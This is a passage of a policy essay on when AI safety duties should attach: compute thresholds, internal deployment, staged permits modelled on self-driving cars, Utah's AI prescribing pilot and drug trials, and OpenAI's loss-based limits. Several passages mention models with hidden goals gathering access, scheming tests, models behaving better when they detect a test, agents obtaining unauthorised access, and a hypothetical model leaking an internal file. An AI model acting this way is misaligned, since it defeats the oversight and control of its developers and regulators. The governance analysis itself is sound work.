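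Newsom was partly right about size in 2024, but the models that have caused trouble since are general-purpose ones from the largest labs, not the small specialised ones he had in mind. The deeper difficulty, even with a perfect threshold, is that nobody knows before a training run starts what the model will be able to do. A rule that applies at that stage can require security, a shutdown procedure and a testing plan, but not test results.

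Supporters of early duties can accept this. The summer's tests most lacked security, shutdown measures and a plan, and these do not depend on a good forecast. Compute can also be a rough measure if it only determines which companies must answer further questions. A low threshold will then catch some harmless models, but their developers will only have to fill in a registration form. It would be a mistake to assume that models below the threshold are safe.

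### Internal deployment

Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, would have the main duties attach when a company starts to use its own model. They worry about two outcomes, both possible before the model has any customers. A model with hidden goals could help to build its successors and gather access and resources in the process. Or a company could pull so far ahead through automated research that it gained enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

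Kwon and Casper add that internal use comes before release. What a company lets its models do this year affects which products exist next year and how soon, so it also affects people who never use the internal model.

Apollo's paper has five proposals, addressed to companies rather than legislators:

- Extend each company's safety policy to internal use, with tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) before staff get the model.
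- Decide who may use it and for what, in tiers that depend on need and possibly on security clearance.
- Set up a team that monitors use day to day and a separate board that oversees the decisions to deploy.
- Write a system card before internal deployment, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.
- Agree emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail.

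The fourth is the most useful of these. It would give officials an account of the model early enough to matter, and it requires work that a careful company must do anyway. Apollo also suggests that governments could offer something in return, such as access to energy or better security. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recommends much the same timing. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tells one company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after".

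The term "broad" is as vague as "extensively" in the state laws. A legislature could set a threshold for users or hours, but a company would still have to decide how to count an agent that runs all night unattended. A lab can also describe nearly everything it does as research, since real work with a new model also tests it.

Even defining "the model" can be hard. Kwon and Casper point out that when internal AI systems call on and modify one another, checking any one component doesn't capture the combined risk.

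Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its compute. A law could use the first of these measurements and impose full duties once AI does more than a certain share of the research. That share would be difficult to measure and open to dispute, but it would at least measure what people fear.

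A simpler definition, based on permissions, would treat use as substantial once a model can change code that other people rely on, start training runs, use company credentials or reach the internet. Granting such access normally leaves a dated record that an auditor could find. This rule would miss access that nobody granted, such as the access OpenAI's agents gained in July. A legislature could partly fix this by counting any access a model obtains, whether or not it was authorized.

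Visibility is the harder problem, because even invited inspectors may be unable to tell the public what they saw. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence, which is much better than silence, but readers have to take the conclusions on trust.

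Defenders of the internal trigger can fairly reply that secrecy is a reason for it. Regulators already handle trade secrets in other industries, and a confidential report to a government office does not reveal them to rivals. The government would need to recruit and fund officials who can understand the report.

### Permission in stages

A licensing scheme can attach duties at more than one stage. The developer first gets permission for a small, closely monitored activity, then uses evidence from it to earn wider permission. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal partly follows this approach, though it concentrates on the last stage. Newsom's recommendations would spread testing across all the stages. Two schemes already in operation, both for AI with narrower uses, show how this works in practice.

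California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a trained person at the wheel, for testing it with nobody inside, and for deploying it to the public. Companies that test the cars must carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent and report collisions within ten days. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers.

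Cruise, owned by General Motors, had all the permits it needed by August 2023, when the commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, but left in place its permit for testing with a person at the wheel.

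The best feature of the scheme is that the regulator could move Cruise back to a stage where a human would catch mistakes, without having to choose between doing nothing and closing the company. It acted within about three weeks, even though Cruise had already received permission to sell.

The episode also showed that stages only work if the evidence from each one reaches the people who decide on the next. The department said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that the video it first saw ended before the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but a bad internet connection had interfered and nobody had described the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. Unlike a crash on a city street, a training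 run has no witnesses who could supply missing evidence.

The separate permits remain, and since July 2026 police can send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. In 2025 the department proposed a minimum amount of testing at each stage, 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, a car that covers 50,000 miles without a serious crash might still have one every 17,000 miles or so. American roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse would take about 240 million miles without a death. A testing minimum screens out bad cars, but the evidence that a good one is safe has to come later, from deployment, so the power to return a car to an earlier stage matters more than the test for entry.

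Utah has adopted staged oversight on a smaller scale. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

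If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates are tolerable for acne cream, because a mistake usually shows on the patient's face, affects one person and stops when the patient stops using the product. The short list of treatments probably does as much for safety as the physicians do. A regulator that wanted to copy Utah for frontier models would need an equivalent of the short list, and there is no obvious one for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

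Medicines have been regulated in stages for much longer. In the United States, a company must send regulators its plan before it first gives a new drug to people, then normally wait 30 days, during which the regulators can stop the trial. Testing usually begins with a few dozen volunteers and works up to hundreds or thousands. Apollo's review of other dangerous fields, including work with pathogens, pesticides and experimental aircraft, found several recurring practices: assessing risk early, telling the authorities what bears on safety, and limiting who has access inside the organisation.

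The comparison with drug trials fails in several ways. A drug has the same ingredients from one phase to the next, while a model may change every week. A bad reaction to a drug harms the volunteer who agreed to take it, but one badly contained run of a model can reach thousands of computers whose owners have never heard of it, so even a small first stage can cause widespread harm. Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave better as a result, which weakens the evidence for moving it to the next stage.

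### OpenAI's common limits

The most developed proposal for stages *within* training came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow. By the time anybody first used such models, companies would also have agreed how to test them and how to attack their safety cases.

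The measure works like this. A language model gives a probability to each token of a text it has not seen. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens)

A lower loss is better. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the loss. A loss of 0.69 then means a perplexity of about 2, the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but says he does not know what they will be.

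That window may not last long. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Successive models would take 11 months to cross a gap of 0.02 at the old pace, but under seven weeks at the new one. If each limit took a year to negotiate, it would always come too late, so the companies would have to agree on several limits in advance.

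A limit on loss catches progress that a limit on compute misses, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss even when it uses no extra chips. But a limit on loss covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later training, so a limit on loss alone would have missed it.

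Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem about Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they were not yet making a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right that it would be easy, since the total loss could be divided by the number of characters instead.

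Zach Stein-Perlman's comment on the same post raises objections that are harder to answer. A company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the abilities that matter. It could also keep improving its algorithms during a pause and jump ahead when the pause ended. And nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or require a delay before deployment. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight.

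The basic idea withstands most of these objections. Tying the next stage of training to better monitoring, and not merely to the passage of time, gives a company a reason to do the safety work first. Companies could supplement the loss figure with results from tests of finished models, and Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements". But the proposal includes no independent judge, so each developer would decide whether it had reached the milestone.

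A public regulator could fill that role, but hardly any has the staff to do it. Khan points out that most of what the federal proposals would need, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions able to assess models, has yet to be built. Permits may also favor large companies, which can withstand the wait more easily than small ones. California and Utah dealt with both problems by starting with a narrow scope. A scheme for frontier models could begin with the few developers near the most dangerous thresholds and exempt everyone else until the regulator has gained experience.

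### One model, four rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, having used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. From April to September, 300 of its 5,000 staff use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. In June, while finishing a task, the model posts an internal file on a public website. In October the company retires the model without ever having sold it.

Models like this are not rare. The charts Kaplan published include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

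If the main duties attach at release, the company in the example never has any. A regulator might examine the old model when its successor goes on sale, but only if it counts the old model as part of the successor's development. By then the June leak is months old and the old model no longer runs.

A training rule set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations also misses it. A rule set at 10<sup>25</sup> requires the company to secure the weights, prepare a shutdown procedure and write a test plan before training begins. The shutdown procedure could be useful in June. But unless the law adds a later check, the company does not have to reassess the risks in April, when the model first gets the access to the company's code that made the leak possible.

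Under an internal-deployment rule, the duties would start in April at the earliest, too late to cover anything that went wrong in earlier tests. If the rule is based on the model's permissions, the company owes an assessment on the day the model gets write access and should have to revise it after the leak. If the rule is based on "extensive" use, and the company takes this to mean use by most of its staff, 300 people out of 5,000 would not meet the threshold.

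Under staged permission, the company needs approval at every stage, first to train the model, then to test it with tools, then to give it to a small group and finally to all 300 engineers. After the leak, the regulator can restrict the model to the small group again, as California did with Cruise, provided somebody reports what happened. But approvals cause delay. If the last three take three weeks each, they add nine weeks to the life of a model that the company wanted for 26. That delay seems reasonable for a model that might be able to break into a bank, but it is too long for one that is only good at tidying up code. The regulator has to tell the two apart before most of the evidence is in.
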